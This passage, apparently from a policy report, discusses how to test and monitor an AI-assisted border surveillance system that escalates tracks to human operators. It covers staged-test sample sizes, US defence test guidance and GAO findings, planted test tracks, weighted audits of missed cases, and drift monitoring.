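| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

Getting a result for every condition would take 14,400 staged crossings, because four groups, four seasons and three kinds of ground make 48 combinations, and each needs 300 cases. At 30 crossings a night, that would take 480 nights. A more realistic plan is to stage 300 cases for each group and spread them over the 12 combinations of season and ground. If all 300 succeed, the testers can state an upper limit of 1% on the error rate for that group. Only 25 of those cases would be on snow-covered rock, so even if all 25 succeed, the testers can only rule out an error rate above about 11% for that condition.

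The cases must also be independent. Fifty frames of one crossing are one case, and 300 walks by the same six volunteers in the same dry week show little about anyone else. Selective risk counts only the tracks the system decides alone, so at 80% coverage testers need 375 tracks to get 300. For injured people, the useful measure is how many the system failed to escalate, and every staged case counts towards it.

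A staged test set has a much higher share of hard cases than a real valley, so its overall error rate will not match the one in the field. It does give a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for each group, which the army can combine with the base rate in a sector to estimate precision there.

### What existing test guidance asks for

An American military manual covers part of this testing. It calls for measuring accuracy, precision and recall (the catch rate), how much work the system can handle, how well people and machines work as a team, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour. Each programme sets its own pass marks. The manual excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it probably applies to a classifier that labels a shape "person" but not to a language model that writes a description of the scene.

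Two nonbinding Department of Defense guidebooks from 2025 give more detail. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can change the output. It calls for early tests of calibrated trust, meaning that users rely on a system as much as its performance warrants. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". A border network that only sends cues is such an aid, so this guidebook doesn't cover it, for much the same reason that the directive on autonomous weapons doesn't.

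| Guidance or test | Covers a system that only sends cues? | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense manual | Probably, if it uses a trained classifier | Accuracy, precision, recall, system capacity, teamwork, drift |
| Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems | Yes | Data, models, calibrated trust, teamwork |
| Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems | No | Does not apply |
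| CBP's autonomy test | Yes | Not published |
| South Korea's trials | Yes | False alarms per 500 metres, without animals, wind or rain |

The two border tests are the ones suppliers have to pass, but they are the least informative about escalation. Neither has a published measure of what operators do with the cues, or of the people the software never showed them. The military manual comes closer, but it does not bind CBP because CBP belongs to another department.

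The office that issued the manual has also shrunk. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to drop functions the law did not require and to cut civilian staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. A separate GAO review found that the testing policies behind most of the Pentagon's spending on weapon systems largely did not reflect leading practices.

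### After the system goes live

Conditions and operators change after the acceptance test. Three kinds of check can keep the escalation threshold appropriate, and each measures something the others do not.

Planted test tracks measure *h* in the same way as the probe trials in the search experiments. The recordings can come from the staged set. If operators catch 80 of 100 planted cases in a month, *h* is about 80%, with a range of roughly 71% to 87%. If they catch 50 of 100 on the night shift, that shift needs more people or fewer cues. Ten planted tracks take about 20 minutes of each shift away from real ones. Operators will learn to recognise repeated recordings, so the army needs a large stock. Live volunteers would also test the cameras, but on a line where soldiers have shot people for crossing, only recordings are safe.

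Planted cues cannot show whom the system missed, but auditors can find these people by reviewing tracks it never escalated. Saketos and colleagues explain why this matters for a system that learns from its reviewers, since it gets feedback only on the cases it escalates. If a few lucky results make it overestimate its accuracy on some kind of case, it stops escalating that kind and never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviewed cases and keeps escalating until the evidence improves. A border system should do the same with any kind of track that auditors have rarely checked.

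A purely random audit finds few rare misses. In the earlier example, 9,781 tracks raised no alert and one of them was a fighter. A sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including him, and a clean sample would rule out only a miss rate above 1%, or about 98 people. Auditors can do better by sampling more of the tracks where misses are likely. They might check one in ten of the tracks that ended without explanation or came close to the threshold, and one in 100 of the rest. Each miss found in the first group then counts as about ten, and each miss in the second as about 100. DeSalvo and colleagues weight cases the same way when they ask experts about only some of them. The auditor should not see the system's label before judging a track, because automation bias affects auditors too.

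Finally, somebody has to notice when conditions at the border change. The manual requires a monitoring plan, timely detection of data drift, and the ability to restore an earlier version of the software if a new one performs badly. Most changes would show up in the share of tracks labelled "unknown", the share escalated, and how often operators disagree with the system. If "unknown" jumps from 10% to 25% in a week with no change in the software, the cause may be a dirty lens, fog, or families fleeing along a path that only herders used before.

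Where brigades take turns guarding the fence, as South Korea's do, *h* can drop the day a new brigade arrives, so the army should plant tracks most often in that brigade's first weeks. When an army moves a line, opens a crossing or updates the software, it should rerun the staged cases for the affected groups before relying on the old threshold again.
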